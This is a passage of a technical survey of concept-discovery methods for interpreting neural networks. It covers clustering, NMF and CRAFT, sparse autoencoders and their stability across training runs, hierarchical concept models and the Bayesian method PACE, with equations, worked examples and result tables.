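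MCD also replaces the cluster centre with a subspace. Suppose two feature vectors point in the same direction, but one is five times as long because the pattern is more pronounced. They may be far apart, and k-means may separate them, although they lie on one line through the origin. Sparse subspace clustering avoids this by writing each feature vector as a combination of a few others,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{j \neq i} r_{ij}\, \phi_j ,$$

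with most coefficients $r_{ij}$ equal to zero. Vectors with large coefficients in each other's sums count as similar, and spectral clustering groups them. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variation, then supplies a basis for each group.

At the last layer, the network's score for a class is $w \cdot \phi + b$, where $\phi$ is the average feature vector and $w$ holds the class's weights. MCD divides $\phi$ into one part $\phi^l$ for each concept and a remainder $\phi^{\perp}$ at right angles to all the concepts:

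$$w \cdot \phi = \sum_l w \cdot \phi^l + w \cdot \phi^{\perp} .$$

Each term is a concept's contribution to the score. For the police van, Vielhaben and colleagues found five concepts, which they describe as windows with livery, livery, blue lights, buildings and tyres. In their example photograph, the first two raised the score most, and the remainder, mainly background, lowered it. TCAV scores do not measure the size of such contributions.

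The contributions add up exactly to the score, but they would for any set of linearly independent subspaces, including random ones. The exact sum therefore does not show that the network divides its computation among these subspaces. The sum is also exact only where the network's remaining steps are linear.

To measure how much the concepts cover without the remainder, Vielhaben and colleagues define a completeness score from the weights,

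$$\eta = 1 - \frac{|w^{\perp}|^2}{|w|^2},$$

where $w^{\perp}$ is the part of $w$ outside all the concept subspaces. On ten ImageNet classes, MCD needed an average of 4.8 concepts to reach $\eta = 0.5$. Running k-means on the same vectors and fitting subspaces afterwards took 2.7, but these concepts were broad and hard to tell apart. Single directions from PCA took 146.7, and Vielhaben and colleagues conclude that subspaces give more concise explanations. That is true of the number of concepts. However, each MCD concept had 44 dimensions on average, so together they used about 210, more than PCA did. A user has fewer concepts to look at, but each can contain much more variation.

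The researchers also erased the image regions belonging to each concept, starting with the most relevant concept, and filled the gaps with plausible pixels. Accuracy fell faster with MCD's concepts than with those from k-means or ACE. With PCA, accuracy stopped falling after the first concept. ACE was at a disadvantage because it doesn't score relevance for individual images, so the researchers had to remove its concepts in order of their scores for the whole class. In a picture of a golden retriever, MCD separated the head from the fur, but the methods that force concepts to be at right angles did not.

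### A tree of word clusters

In text, each word is already a unit, so clustering needs no segmentation. Dalvi and colleagues applied it to BERT, a language model that gives a word a different embedding in each sentence. They used agglomerative clustering, which starts with every occurrence of a word as its own cluster and repeatedly merges two clusters. Under Ward's criterion, it picks the pair $A$, $B$ whose merger increases the total squared distance to the centres least, an increase of

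$$\frac{|A|\,|B|}{|A| + |B|}\, \lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2 .$$

The mergers form a tree. The method's memory use grows with the square of the number of embeddings, and clustering 200,000 takes about 400 gigabytes. To limit this, Dalvi and colleagues reduced about five million words of news text to 210,000 by leaving out grammatical words like "the", words that occurred only once, and words that occurred more than ten times. The clusters therefore cannot show how BERT represents common words.

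They stopped at 1,000 clusters, a compromise between many very large clusters and many tiny ones. Users can still see broader groupings by looking at the next merger up the tree. For example, a cluster of decimal numbers used as percentages merges with a neighbouring cluster of decimal numbers used for money to form a cluster of decimal numbers. Annotators found most of the clusters they examined meaningful.

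Each occurrence of a word still belongs to only one cluster at each level, and the members of many clusters share several properties. One cluster contained superlative adjectives that all ended in "-est", so it is unclear from the cluster alone whether they were grouped by grammar or spelling. Clusters based on shared letter sequences were most common in the lowest layer, while those based on parts of speech were more common in the middle and upper layers.

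Dalvi and colleagues tried assigning new words to the nearest cluster centre, but this was inaccurate because the clusters had irregular shapes, so they trained a classifier instead. This is further evidence that a centre can be a poor summary of a concept.

The clusters describe how BERT represents words but do not show which clusters affect a prediction. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) adapts the method to explain predictions. For classifiers of whole sentences, it clusters sentence embeddings together with word embeddings, so one cluster can contain both.

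### Better segments from large segmentation models

Recent methods often replace SLIC with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which *Segment Anything* (2023) introduced. SAM outlines a region in response to a prompt such as a point or a box, and can also segment a whole image without user input. *Re-purposing SAM into Efficient Visual Projectors for MLLM-Based Referring Image Segmentation* (2025) compared the two in a system that locates objects from verbal descriptions. SLIC often merged an object with its background or cut a large object into pieces, and the system performed much better with SAM's segments.

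*Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (2025) combines SAM with MCD, whose concepts can be hard for people to understand. It clusters SAM's segments and replaces the usual padding with a masking technique made for convolutional networks, which reduces noise from the blank area. It keeps how MCD divides the score among concepts. In its experiments, which included human studies, the explanations were more precise and reliable than those of earlier methods. It derives the number of clusters for a class from the average number of segments SAM finds in an image. This removes one arbitrary setting, but a class can have more concepts than any single image shows. Vielhaben and colleagues' objection to ACE also applies here, since SAM's segments do not depend on the network under study.

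*Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (2024) addresses that objection by deriving the segments from the network's own features. It then passes each segment on its own through the network, so that the surroundings don't affect its embedding, and clusters the embeddings separately for each layer. *CLEAR-HPV* (2026) divides microscope images of tissue into tiles and runs k-means on the tiles' embeddings inside the trained slide classifier it explains, so the clusters reflect what that classifier learnt about the slides.

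Researchers can also use SAM's segments to build new classifiers. *DCBM* (2024) crops the regions that SAM or a similar model proposes, clusters the crops, and uses the clusters as the concepts of a bottleneck model. On ImageNet, it needs 96% fewer images to generate the concepts than other methods that derive them from data. But its crops are rectangular, so they can include background along with the object.

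More accurate outlines do not determine what counts as one concept. *Retrieve and Segment* (2026) found that a newer version of SAM followed the edges of objects closely, but sometimes merged regions with different meanings or split one object into several. *SAM 3* (2025) presents the latest version, which finds every instance of a concept in an image, but only after a user supplies a short noun phrase or an example. It therefore locates concepts that humans have defined. It also works best for objects. In an example from *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* (Wu, Liu and Zhen, 2026), it found the sofa and the mirror in a picture but returned nothing for "shadow".

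## Factorising activations into sparse dictionaries

A clustering method assigns each piece of an image to one concept, so it cannot record that a wing is both red and pointed. Factorisation methods instead describe an embedding as a weighted sum of several concepts. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) showed that the common clustering and factorisation methods solve the same problem under different constraints.

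### One problem, four sets of constraints

Stack the embeddings of $n$ image pieces as the rows of a matrix $A$. The problem is to find two smaller matrices $U$ and $V$ that minimise

$$\lVert A - UV^{\top} \rVert_F^2 ,$$

the sum of the squared errors over all entries. Each column of $V$ is a concept vector, and the columns together form the dictionary. Each row of $U$ is a code, which states how much of each concept one piece contains.

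| Method | Constraint on the codes $U$ | Constraint on the dictionary $V$ |
|---|---|---|
| k-means, as in ACE | A single 1 in each row, zeros elsewhere | None |
| PCA | None | Concept vectors at right angles and of length 1 |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | No negative entries | No negative entries |
| Sparse autoencoder | A neural network computes each row from the embedding, with few non-zero entries | None |

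Suppose embeddings have two dimensions, a patch of fur has the embedding $(2, 0)$ and a patch of grass has $(0, 2)$. If nearly all patches show only fur or only grass, k-means puts its two centroids at these points. A patch that shows both has the embedding $(2, 2)$. It lies at squared distance 4 from each centroid, but k-means must assign it to just one, which loses either the fur or the grass. NMF with the same two vectors gives the patch the code $(1, 1)$ and reconstructs it exactly, since $1 \cdot (2, 0) + 1 \cdot (0, 2) = (2, 2)$.

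PCA also reconstructs this patch exactly, but from different concepts. If fur and grass are equally common, its directions are $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, up to scale. A user would have to interpret "fur plus grass" and "fur minus grass". This is the same 45-degree rotation that mixed colour and size in the VAE example.

NMF excludes the rotation because $(1, -1)$ has a negative entry. In this example, the data determine the dictionary up to order and scale, because only the two axes can produce both pure fur and pure grass without subtracting anything. That depends on having pure patches. If every patch contained both fur and grass, with embeddings between $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$, NMF could reconstruct them all without error using the axes, $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$ themselves, or many pairs in between. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), who apply NMF to image classifiers in *CRAFT*, acknowledge that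 the factorisation is generally not unique.

The 2023 comparison by Fel and colleagues measured these differences on ten ImageNet classes. For a ResNet-50 classifier, the relative reconstruction error was 0.54 with PCA, 0.57 with NMF and 0.66 with k-means. PCA always has the lowest squared error possible for a dictionary of its size. But its codes contained no zeros, so every concept contributed to every image, whereas the codes were 44% zeros with NMF and 95% with k-means. PCA's concepts also changed most when the researchers extracted them from different subsets of the images. They chose NMF as the best compromise. PCA also captures variation, which is a weakness when explaining a single class. If every picture of a dog shows the head, the head varies little and PCA may miss it.

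### How CRAFT finds and ranks concepts

CRAFT explains one class at a time. It starts with the images the network assigns to that class, including misclassified ones, because it aims to explain the network rather than the labels. It takes random crops of these images and enlarges them to the network's input size. Modern networks are often trained on such crops, so they are less unusual inputs than ACE's segments on a grey background. CRAFT then embeds the crops and applies NMF, which requires a layer without negative activations. To describe a new image, it keeps the dictionary fixed and finds the non-negative code that best reconstructs the image's embedding.

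In its last layers, a classifier tends to merge everything that belongs to a class, so several concepts may blend into one. When a concept looks incoherent, CRAFT recursively splits it into sub-concepts by taking the 10% of crops with the highest values for that concept, embedding them at an earlier layer, and factorising them again.

Fel and colleagues tested this by showing people five crops and asking them to find the one from a different concept. The 37 non-experts found it 61% of the time for concepts and 67% for sub-concepts, where guessing would give 20%. The 36 experts improved from 70% to 75%, but that difference could be due to chance. When asked whether a crop fitted better with its concept or its sub-concept, both groups chose the sub-concept about three-quarters of the time. Any method that narrows a group to more similar crops would probably pass this last test.

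A concept can be useful for rebuilding the activations without affecting the prediction. Grass may be prominent in the embeddings of St Bernard pictures even if the network does not need it to recognise the dog. CRAFT therefore multiplies each concept's value by a random number $M_i$ between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and records the network's output $Y$. The importance of concept $i$ is its total Sobol index,

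$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{M_{\sim i}}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{M_i}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)},$$

where $M_{\sim i}$ stands for all the random numbers except the $i$-th. The numerator is the variance that remains, on average, when only concept $i$ can still change.

If the output depended on fur alone, fur would have an index of 1 and grass an index of 0. If the output were the product of the two random numbers, each concept would have an index of $4/7$. These indices add up to more than 1 because each includes the interaction between fur and grass. When the researchers removed concepts, CRAFT's ranking predicted the change in output better than TCAV's did. One weakness is that the random numbers are independent, so some of their combinations may never occur in real images.

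At the layer just before the output, a class score is a weighted sum of the activations, so concepts cannot interact in their effect on the score. The 2023 comparison proves that several simpler measures rank the concepts optimally for removal tests at this layer. These measures apply to single images, so Fel and colleagues could also look for the concepts behind errors. Peel texture was the most important concept in 90% of the lemon pictures, and a similar peel led the network to call an orange a lemon. The network was right only 40% of the time when "pile of round, yellow objects" was the most important concept.

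The CRAFT paper also reports an experiment on whether the method helps people predict a classifier's behaviour. Participants studied images with the classifier's answers and an explanation, then guessed its answers to new images. For a biased classifier of huskies and wolves, participants with CRAFT were right 95.5% of the time in the last of three sessions, compared with 72.7% for those with ACE and 62.9% for those without any explanation. CRAFT's advantage was much smaller for leaves. For two species of fox, no method helped overall, and participants with CRAFT did worse in the last session than those without explanations (49% against 59%). Discovered concepts seem to help most when the classifier follows a simple rule that people would not have guessed.

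### A classifier built on the discovered concepts

CRAFT leaves the network unchanged, whereas *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2025) uses CRAFT's concepts to replace the network's last step. The paper's unsupervised concept bottleneck model (UCBM) extracts a dictionary from a trained network's activations, then scores each image on each concept by the cosine similarity between the image's embedding and the concept vector. A linear classifier trained on class labels predicts the class from these scores.

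Cosine similarities are rarely zero. With the dictionary $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$, a patch that exactly matches the first concept still has a similarity of 0.8 to the second. Without further measures, nearly every concept would therefore influence every prediction. UCBM adds a selector between the scores $s(x)$ and the classifier:

$$\pi(x) = \mathrm{TopK}\big(s(x) - o\big), \qquad \hat{y} = W\pi(x) + b .$$

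The offsets $o$ are learned, and TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the others to zero. The selected concepts vary by image, while a penalty on $W$ keeps the number of concepts per class small. Schrodi and colleagues also switch off random concepts during training, because early versions relied too much on a single concept.

The table compares UCBM with Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM, two earlier bottleneck models whose concepts come from text descriptions. A concept counts as active if it is non-zero for the image and has a weight for at least one class.

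| Model | ImageNet accuracy | CUB accuracy | Places-365 accuracy | Active concepts per ImageNet image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 80.9% | 76.7% | 53.7% | not applicable |
| Label-free CBM | 78.1% | 74.4% | 50.7% | 4,238 |
| VLG-CBM | 78.8% | 75.4% | 51.7% | 3,019 |
| UCBM without selection | 79.8% | 75.2% | 52.4% | 3,000 |
| UCBM with TopK selection | 79.3% | 75.0% | 51.2% | 42 |

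On ImageNet, selection keeps only 1.4% of the concepts active and lowers accuracy by half a percentage point. On CUB, it keeps 32%. The advantage over VLG-CBM varies by dataset, and VLG-CBM is slightly more accurate on CUB and Places-365.

High accuracy does not show that the concepts are meaningful, because earlier studies found that bottleneck models with many random concepts can also be accurate. This happens through concept leakage, where the scores together carry information about the class that belongs to none of the concepts. In UCBM, accuracy with random vectors fell quickly as $k$ decreased, while accuracy with discovered concepts stayed high. This comparison is better evidence than the accuracy figures themselves because it shows that a few discovered concepts carry much more class information than a few random directions, though not that each concept corresponds to something a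 person would name.

The concepts have no names, and users see only the image crops that match them best. Schrodi and colleagues had GPT-4o describe the concepts, but many of the descriptions were poor, especially for abstract concepts. Even so, participants in their user study strongly preferred UCBM's explanations to those of Label-free CBM, which often cited concepts absent from the image.

### Sparse autoencoders

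Standard solvers for k-means, PCA and NMF do not naturally work through the data in small batches, which makes them awkward for very large collections of activations. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary with the same training procedure as other neural networks. For an embedding $a$, it computes

$$z = \sigma(Wa + b), \qquad \hat{a} = Dz .$$

The encoder, which usually has one layer, as here, produces the code $z$, and $\sigma$ sets most of its entries to zero. Researchers usually call the entries of $z$ latents or features. The columns of $D$ are the concept vectors. The decoder is linear, as in NMF, but the encoder is not. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) suggests that this non-linear step, which PCA lacks, may be essential for finding good concepts.

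The original version uses ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and adds a sparsity penalty to the reconstruction error:

$$L = \lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

Here $\lVert z \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values in the code. The concept vectors must have length 1, since training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the code and lengthening the vectors. A TopK autoencoder doesn't need this penalty, because it keeps only the $k$ largest values. JumpReLU keeps the values that exceed a learned threshold.

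The dictionary can have many more concepts than the embedding has dimensions. This is useful if the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, in which case single neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana et al., 2025) found in tests on four large vision models that sparse autoencoders reconstructed activations better than variants of NMF at the same sparsity.

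A large dictionary also allows several descriptions of the same embedding. If a dictionary with unit vectors for fur and grass also has a third vector, $(0.71, 0.71)$, for "dog on lawn", the patch $(2, 2)$ can be coded as $(2, 2, 0)$, with a penalty of 4, or as $(0, 0, 2.83)$, with a penalty of 2.83. The lower penalty favours the second code, which records neither fur nor grass. Similarly, in a language model, a feature for words starting with "L" may stay inactive on "lion" because a more specific feature for "lion" is active instead. Sparsity can thus bring back the problem of "red and pointed" clusters that factorisation was meant to solve.

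### Training the same autoencoder twice

If a sparse autoencoder recovered the concepts a network uses, training it again with a different random seed should give the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this on language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two TopK autoencoders with about 32,000 features each on one layer of Pythia 160M, using the same text in the same order. They then paired the features across the two autoencoders to maximise the average cosine similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 both times.

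Only 42% of the features were shared. Autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, shared 30% of them. Among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in each had no counterpart in the other eight.

Many of the unshared features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. This description was accurate in an automated test, yet the feature's match in the other autoencoder had a similarity of only 0.10. A single run therefore misses concepts that people could interpret.

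The settings make a large difference. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with longer training, and less with larger dictionaries or a higher $k$. ReLU autoencoders with the sparsity penalty were more stable than TopK ones, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU autoencoders on GPT-2 had found more than 90% of features in common. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features were stable at $k = 64$ and 56% at $k = 128$ after training on a billion tokens, but almost none were at $k = 256$. The paper's six statistics from a single run predicted fairly well which features would reappear, ranking a stable feature above an unstable one 87% of the time, compared with 61% for a feature's frequency alone. Users could therefore find the reliable features without training several autoencoders.

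The instability may matter less than these percentages suggest. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable features have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface forms in the text. They also tend to lie in subspaces that reappear from run to run, as if every run found the plane of colour and size from the VAE example but chose different axes within it. Gerasimov and colleagues also built more stable autoencoders by pooling the distinct features of several runs, without reducing the variance explained.

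Vision models show the same instability. In one comparison of two runs, the second most important concept for "rabbit" in one run had no close counterpart in the other. Fel and colleagues pair the concept vectors from two runs and average the cosine similarities of the pairs. For TopK autoencoders on the vision model DINOv2, the average was about 0.5, which they interpret to mean that about half the concepts recurred in the second run and half were new. An average of 0.5 could also mean that every concept changed somewhat, but the similarities in Paulo and Belrose's language models did split into a high group and a low group.

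Their remedy, the archetypal sparse autoencoder, restricts where concept vectors can lie. Each must be a weighted average of actual embeddings,

$$d_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, a_j, \qquad w_{ij} \geq 0, \quad \sum_j w_{ij} = 1 .$$

In the example with fur and grass, the permitted vectors fill the triangle with corners $(2, 0)$, $(0, 2)$ and $(2, 2)$, so a vector like $(3, -1)$ is impossible. A relaxed version allows vectors slightly outside this region. The archetypal autoencoders were about as stable as the older dictionary methods, and the relaxed version reconstructed activations as well as ordinary sparse autoencoders did.

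A dictionary must be stable to count as a description of the network, but stability is not enough. K-means was the most stable method in the 2023 comparison but also had the largest reconstruction error. A constraint can make every run return the same concepts even if the network doesn't use them. Fel and colleagues therefore also tested whether the dictionaries recover known classification directions and separate artificial mixtures of images. The relaxed version gave more structured results on both tests.

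### The geometry an encoder assumes

Even a perfectly stable autoencoder can find only concepts that its encoder can separate. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur et al., 2025) examines a feature's receptive field, the set of embeddings that activate it. The encoder's form determines what shapes this set can have. A feature stands for a single concept only if its receptive field matches the region where the concept lies, so every encoder implies an assumption about how concepts are arranged.

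A ReLU feature is active when $w \cdot a + b > 0$, that is, when the embedding $a$ lies on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose pale, grey and black plumage lie at increasing distances from the origin along one direction. A ReLU feature can respond to black alone or to grey and black, but not to grey alone. A TopK encoder without a bias cannot separate black from grey by distance, because lengthening an embedding multiplies all its scores by the same factor and the same features remain the largest. Hindupur and colleagues conclude that someone who knows how concepts are arranged should choose an encoder to suit them, but in concept discovery the arrangement is usually part of what one wants to find out.

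*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) examines concepts that form a curve or surface, as a continuous range of hues might. Standard sparse autoencoders treat concepts as directions, so they need a group of vectors whose combinations contain the whole curve. Other dictionary methods treat concepts as points and place landmarks along the curve. In either case, someone inspecting the features one at a time would see several partial hues rather than a single concept of hue.

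### Finer concepts below labelled ones

Sometimes concept labels exist but are coarse. A data set may record that a picture contains vegetables without saying which. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* uses sparse autoencoders to find the finer concepts. It starts from a concept embedding model (CEM), a kind of bottleneck model that represents each labelled concept by a vector instead of a single number. The model computes one vector for the concept's presence and one for its absence, and mixes them according to the predicted probability $\hat{p}_i$:

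$$\hat{c}_i = \hat{p}_i\, \hat{c}_i^{+} + (1 - \hat{p}_i)\, \hat{c}_i^{-} .$$

The vector for "contains vegetables" can also hold information about onions and carrots if that helps to predict the class. This would count as leakage in an ordinary bottleneck model, but a procedure called Concept Splitting uses it to discover sub-concepts. It separates the embeddings of images where the model predicts vegetables from the rest and trains a sparse autoencoder on each group. Each feature is a candidate sub-concept. Images that activate it get the label "present" and all others get "absent".

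These automatic labels then help train a new classifier, the hierarchical concept embedding model (HiCEM), in which each sub-concept belongs to a parent. If a user corrects the model by marking "contains onions" as present, the model also marks "contains vegetables" as present.

To evaluate the method, the researchers withheld finer human labels on five data sets and paired each withheld concept with the feature that predicted it best. They kept a pair only if its ROC-AUC exceeded 0.7. This score is the chance that an image with the concept ranks above one without it, so 0.5 means guessing. HiCEM's average ROC-AUC for the discovered sub-concepts ranged from 0.85 on CUB to 0.93 on two simpler data sets. The same architecture without the labels from Concept Splitting scored between 0.73 and 0.88. However, the final models included only the features that had matched a withheld concept, so the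 averages leave out the failures, and human labels helped decide which discoveries the model used.

ImageNet has no such finer labels, so 20 participants judged the results. They agreed that an image showed its automatically named sub-concept 55% of the time, compared with 1% for random images. Disagreement could reflect a bad name as well as a bad concept. HiCEM classified 74% of CUB birds correctly, the CEM 76%, and an unconstrained network 80%.

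*Digging Deeper* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) extends the hierarchy by another level. Its sparse autoencoder has a small additional dictionary for each top-level feature, which it uses only when that feature is active. A feature for apples can then have a more specific feature for red apples under it. The corresponding classifier, Deep-HiCEM, was at most about one percentage point less accurate than HiCEM on the five data sets tested. On computer-generated kitchen scenes, the only data with labels for both levels, the average ROC-AUC was 0.80 for ingredients and 0.79 for their varieties. Correcting discovered concepts by hand often improved the predictions, but for some concepts it made no difference or reduced accuracy.

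Both methods still need class labels and a label for every top-level concept in every training image. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* suggests that language models could supply the top-level labels cheaply, or that related classes could be grouped. The choice of top-level concepts also limits what the methods can find, because a sub-concept must occur only when its parent is present or only when its parent is absent. The colour red, for example, cannot be a sub-concept of "contains vegetables" because it appears on both tomatoes and teapots.

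## Bayesian graphical models of embeddings

Once k-means has learned its centres, or NMF its dictionary, each method describes every patch of an image without using the rest of the image, even when that context would show whether a blue patch is sea or sky. A Bayesian graphical model can use it. Such a model specifies a set of random variables and the dependencies between them, and it can connect every patch to a mixture of concepts for the whole image.

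### Topics in documents

The idea comes from latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a model of text that David Blei, Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan published in 2003. LDA treats a topic as a probability distribution over words and a document as a mixture of topics. It assumes that a document comes about as follows:

1. Draw the document's topic proportions $\theta$ from a Dirichlet distribution with parameters $\alpha$.
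2. For each word position, draw a topic $z$ with probabilities $\theta$.
3. Draw the word from that topic's distribution.

An article about bird migration might be 70% about birds and 30% about weather. Inference estimates both the topics and their proportions from the words alone, without topic labels. Words that often occur in the same documents end up in the same topic because this makes the collection more probable under the model.

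The Dirichlet distribution is a distribution over lists of proportions that add up to 1. Its density is

$$p(\theta) \propto \prod_k \theta_k^{\alpha_k - 1}.$$

When every $\alpha_k$ is below 1, the density is highest where most proportions are close to zero, so the Dirichlet prior favours documents with few topics. With two topics and both parameters at 0.1, the probability that one topic takes up more than 90% of the document is 0.81. With both at 1, all splits are equally likely and the probability is 0.20. With both at 10, the probability is almost zero.

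### PACE: patches in place of words

*Probabilistic Conceptual Explainers* (Wang, Tan and Wang, 2024) adapted the topic model to vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and computes an embedding for each patch that also depends on its surroundings. The method, PACE, treats images as documents, patches as words and concepts as topics. Embeddings do not come from a fixed vocabulary, so PACE models each concept $k$ as a normal distribution in embedding space, with mean $\mu_k$ and covariance $\Sigma_k$.

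PACE is a post-hoc method. It takes a trained network's embeddings and predictions as data and assumes that they arose in this order:

1. Draw the image's concept proportions $\theta$ from a Dirichlet distribution.
2. For each patch $j$, draw a concept $z_j$ with probabilities $\theta$, then draw the embedding $e_j$ from that concept's normal distribution.
3. Draw the network's predicted class $\hat{y}$ from a linear classifier applied to the shares of patches that belong to each concept.
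4. For an altered copy of the image, draw a variable that states whether the two have the same original. The more their concept shares overlap, the more probable this is.

The network works in the opposite direction, from pixels to embeddings to a class. PACE therefore describes the network's activations statistically but does not reproduce the steps the network takes to compute them.

The transformer predicts the class from a summary vector that draws on some patches more than others, and the attention weight $a_j$ measures how much it draws on patch $j$ in the last layer. PACE uses these weights as counts, so in an image with $J$ patches, a patch with a weight of 0.2 counts as $0.2J$ patches. The concepts therefore form mainly around patches with high attention, although high attention does not prove that a patch affected the prediction.

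The exact posterior is too hard to compute, so PACE approximates the distribution of $\theta$ by a Dirichlet distribution with parameters $\gamma$, and the distribution of each $z_j$ by a list of probabilities $\phi_j$. It then maximises an ELBO with three terms,

$$L = L_e + L_f + L_s .$$

The first term, $L_e$, is high when the concepts make the embeddings probable and stay close to the prior. $L_f$ is the expected log-probability of the network's prediction given the patches' concepts. $L_s$ is high when an image's concepts are more similar to those of its altered copy than to those of other images.

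Training alternates between images and concepts. For each image, PACE updates the patch probabilities by

$$\phi_{jk} \propto \frac{1}{|\Sigma_k|^{1/2}} \exp\Big[\Psi(\gamma_k) - \tfrac{1}{2}\, a_j\, (e_j - \mu_k)^{\top} \Sigma_k^{-1} (e_j - \mu_k) + \dots\Big],$$

where the dots stand for the influence of $L_f$ and $L_s$, and $\Psi$ is the digamma function, which is close to the logarithm for large numbers. It then updates the image-level parameters by

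$$\gamma_k = \alpha_k + \sum_j \phi_{jk}\, a_j$$

and repeats both steps until the values settle. After going through the images, it moves each concept's mean to the weighted average of all embeddings,

$$\mu_k = \frac{\sum_{m,j} \phi_{mjk}\, a_{mj}\, e_{mj}}{\sum_{m,j} \phi_{mjk}\, a_{mj}},$$

where $m$ numbers the images, and updates the covariance with the same weights.

### One patch and two concepts

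A one-dimensional example shows the effect of the image-level mixture. Suppose two concepts have means 0 and 4, both with variance 1, and a patch has embedding 1 and attention weight 1. The squared distances from the patch to the two means are 1 and 9. If the image-level mixture gives both concepts equal weight, and the prediction and stability terms are ignored, the odds for the first concept are $e^{-0.5}$ to $e^{-4.5}$, or about 55 to 1, so the patch belongs to it with probability 0.98.

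Now suppose most of the image belongs to the second concept, with $\gamma = (1, 9)$. Since $\Psi(1) = -0.58$ and $\Psi(9) = 2.14$, the exponent for the second concept rises by 2.72 relative to the first. The odds in favor of the first concept fall to $e^{4 - 2.72}$, or 3.6 to 1, and its probability falls to 0.78. The embedding and the concepts have not changed, so the difference comes entirely from the other patches. K-means would assign the patch to the first concept in both cases, with no measure of uncertainty.

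This helps if the patch is ambiguous and the image is uniform. It can also do harm, because it pulls a small detail unlike the rest of the image, such as a red beak among green leaves, towards the dominant concept.

The strength of the effect in real images depends on the scale of the attention weights. Wang and colleagues describe counting each patch $J a_j$ times, which averages about 1, but their update formulas use $a_j$ alone. With 197 patches, the average weight is about 0.005. If the image favoured neither concept, our patch would belong to the first with probability 0.505, so its embedding would hardly matter. But real embeddings have 768 dimensions, and distances summed over that many can be large enough to matter even with weights this small. If the updates use $J a_j$ instead, such distances may leave the image-level mixture with little influence.

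Stretching one axis of the embedding space affects k-means but not PACE, because PACE's means and covariances can stretch with the embeddings, leaving every patch's probabilities the same. PACE's concepts therefore depend less on the scale at which the network stores a property, but the method has many more parameters to estimate.

PACE treats an image as a mixture of concepts but, like a clustering method, assumes that each patch has exactly one. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 for a patch therefore mean that either concept could be the right one, not that the patch contains both, as a patch showing a red, pointed wing would.

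### Five requirements and their tests

Wang and colleagues set five requirements for explanations of vision transformers. They measured the first three as follows:

- Faithfulness is how accurately a logistic regression predicts the network's class from the concept proportions $\theta$.
- Stability is the relative change $\lVert \theta - \theta' \rVert / \lVert \theta \rVert$ between an image and an altered copy, with lower values being better.
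- Sparsity is the fraction of concepts whose proportion is close to zero in an image.

The fourth requirement is an explanation at three levels: the data set, the image and the patch. The fifth is parsimony, which means using few concepts in total. It differs from sparsity because each image could use a single concept even if the data set as a whole used thousands.

The tests used one artificial and three real data sets. The artificial one, Color, contains 2,000 blurred patterns on a black background, with red and yellow in one class and green and blue in the other. The real ones show 102 kinds of flower, 196 car models and the 200 bird species of CUB. The table compares PACE with CRAFT and four attribution methods, which score the importance of the 768 embedding dimensions rather than look for concepts. PACE and CRAFT each had 100 concepts. Higher values are better for faithfulness and sparsity,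 and lower values are better for stability.

| Measure | Data set | PACE | CRAFT | Saliency | Adversarial gradient integration | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Color | 1.00 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Faithfulness | Flower | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.06 |
| Faithfulness | Cars | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| Faithfulness | CUB | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.03 |
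| Stability | Color | 0.20 | 4.49 | 0.35 | 1.40 | 4.39 | 1.50 |
| Stability | Flower | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 1.21 | 0.92 | 1.54 |
| Stability | Cars | 0.05 | 1.76 | 0.43 | 1.83 | 1.21 | 1.45 |
| Stability | CUB | 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 2.53 | 1.55 | 1.80 |
| Sparsity | Color | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Sparsity | Flower | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| Sparsity | Cars | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.52 |
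| Sparsity | CUB | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.55 |

On the Color dataset, PACE's four main concepts were the four colours, and about three of its 100 concepts were active in an average image. For the black-footed albatross in CUB, Wang and colleagues looked at the most typical patches and named the main concepts "ocean background", "brown feather" and "long wing".

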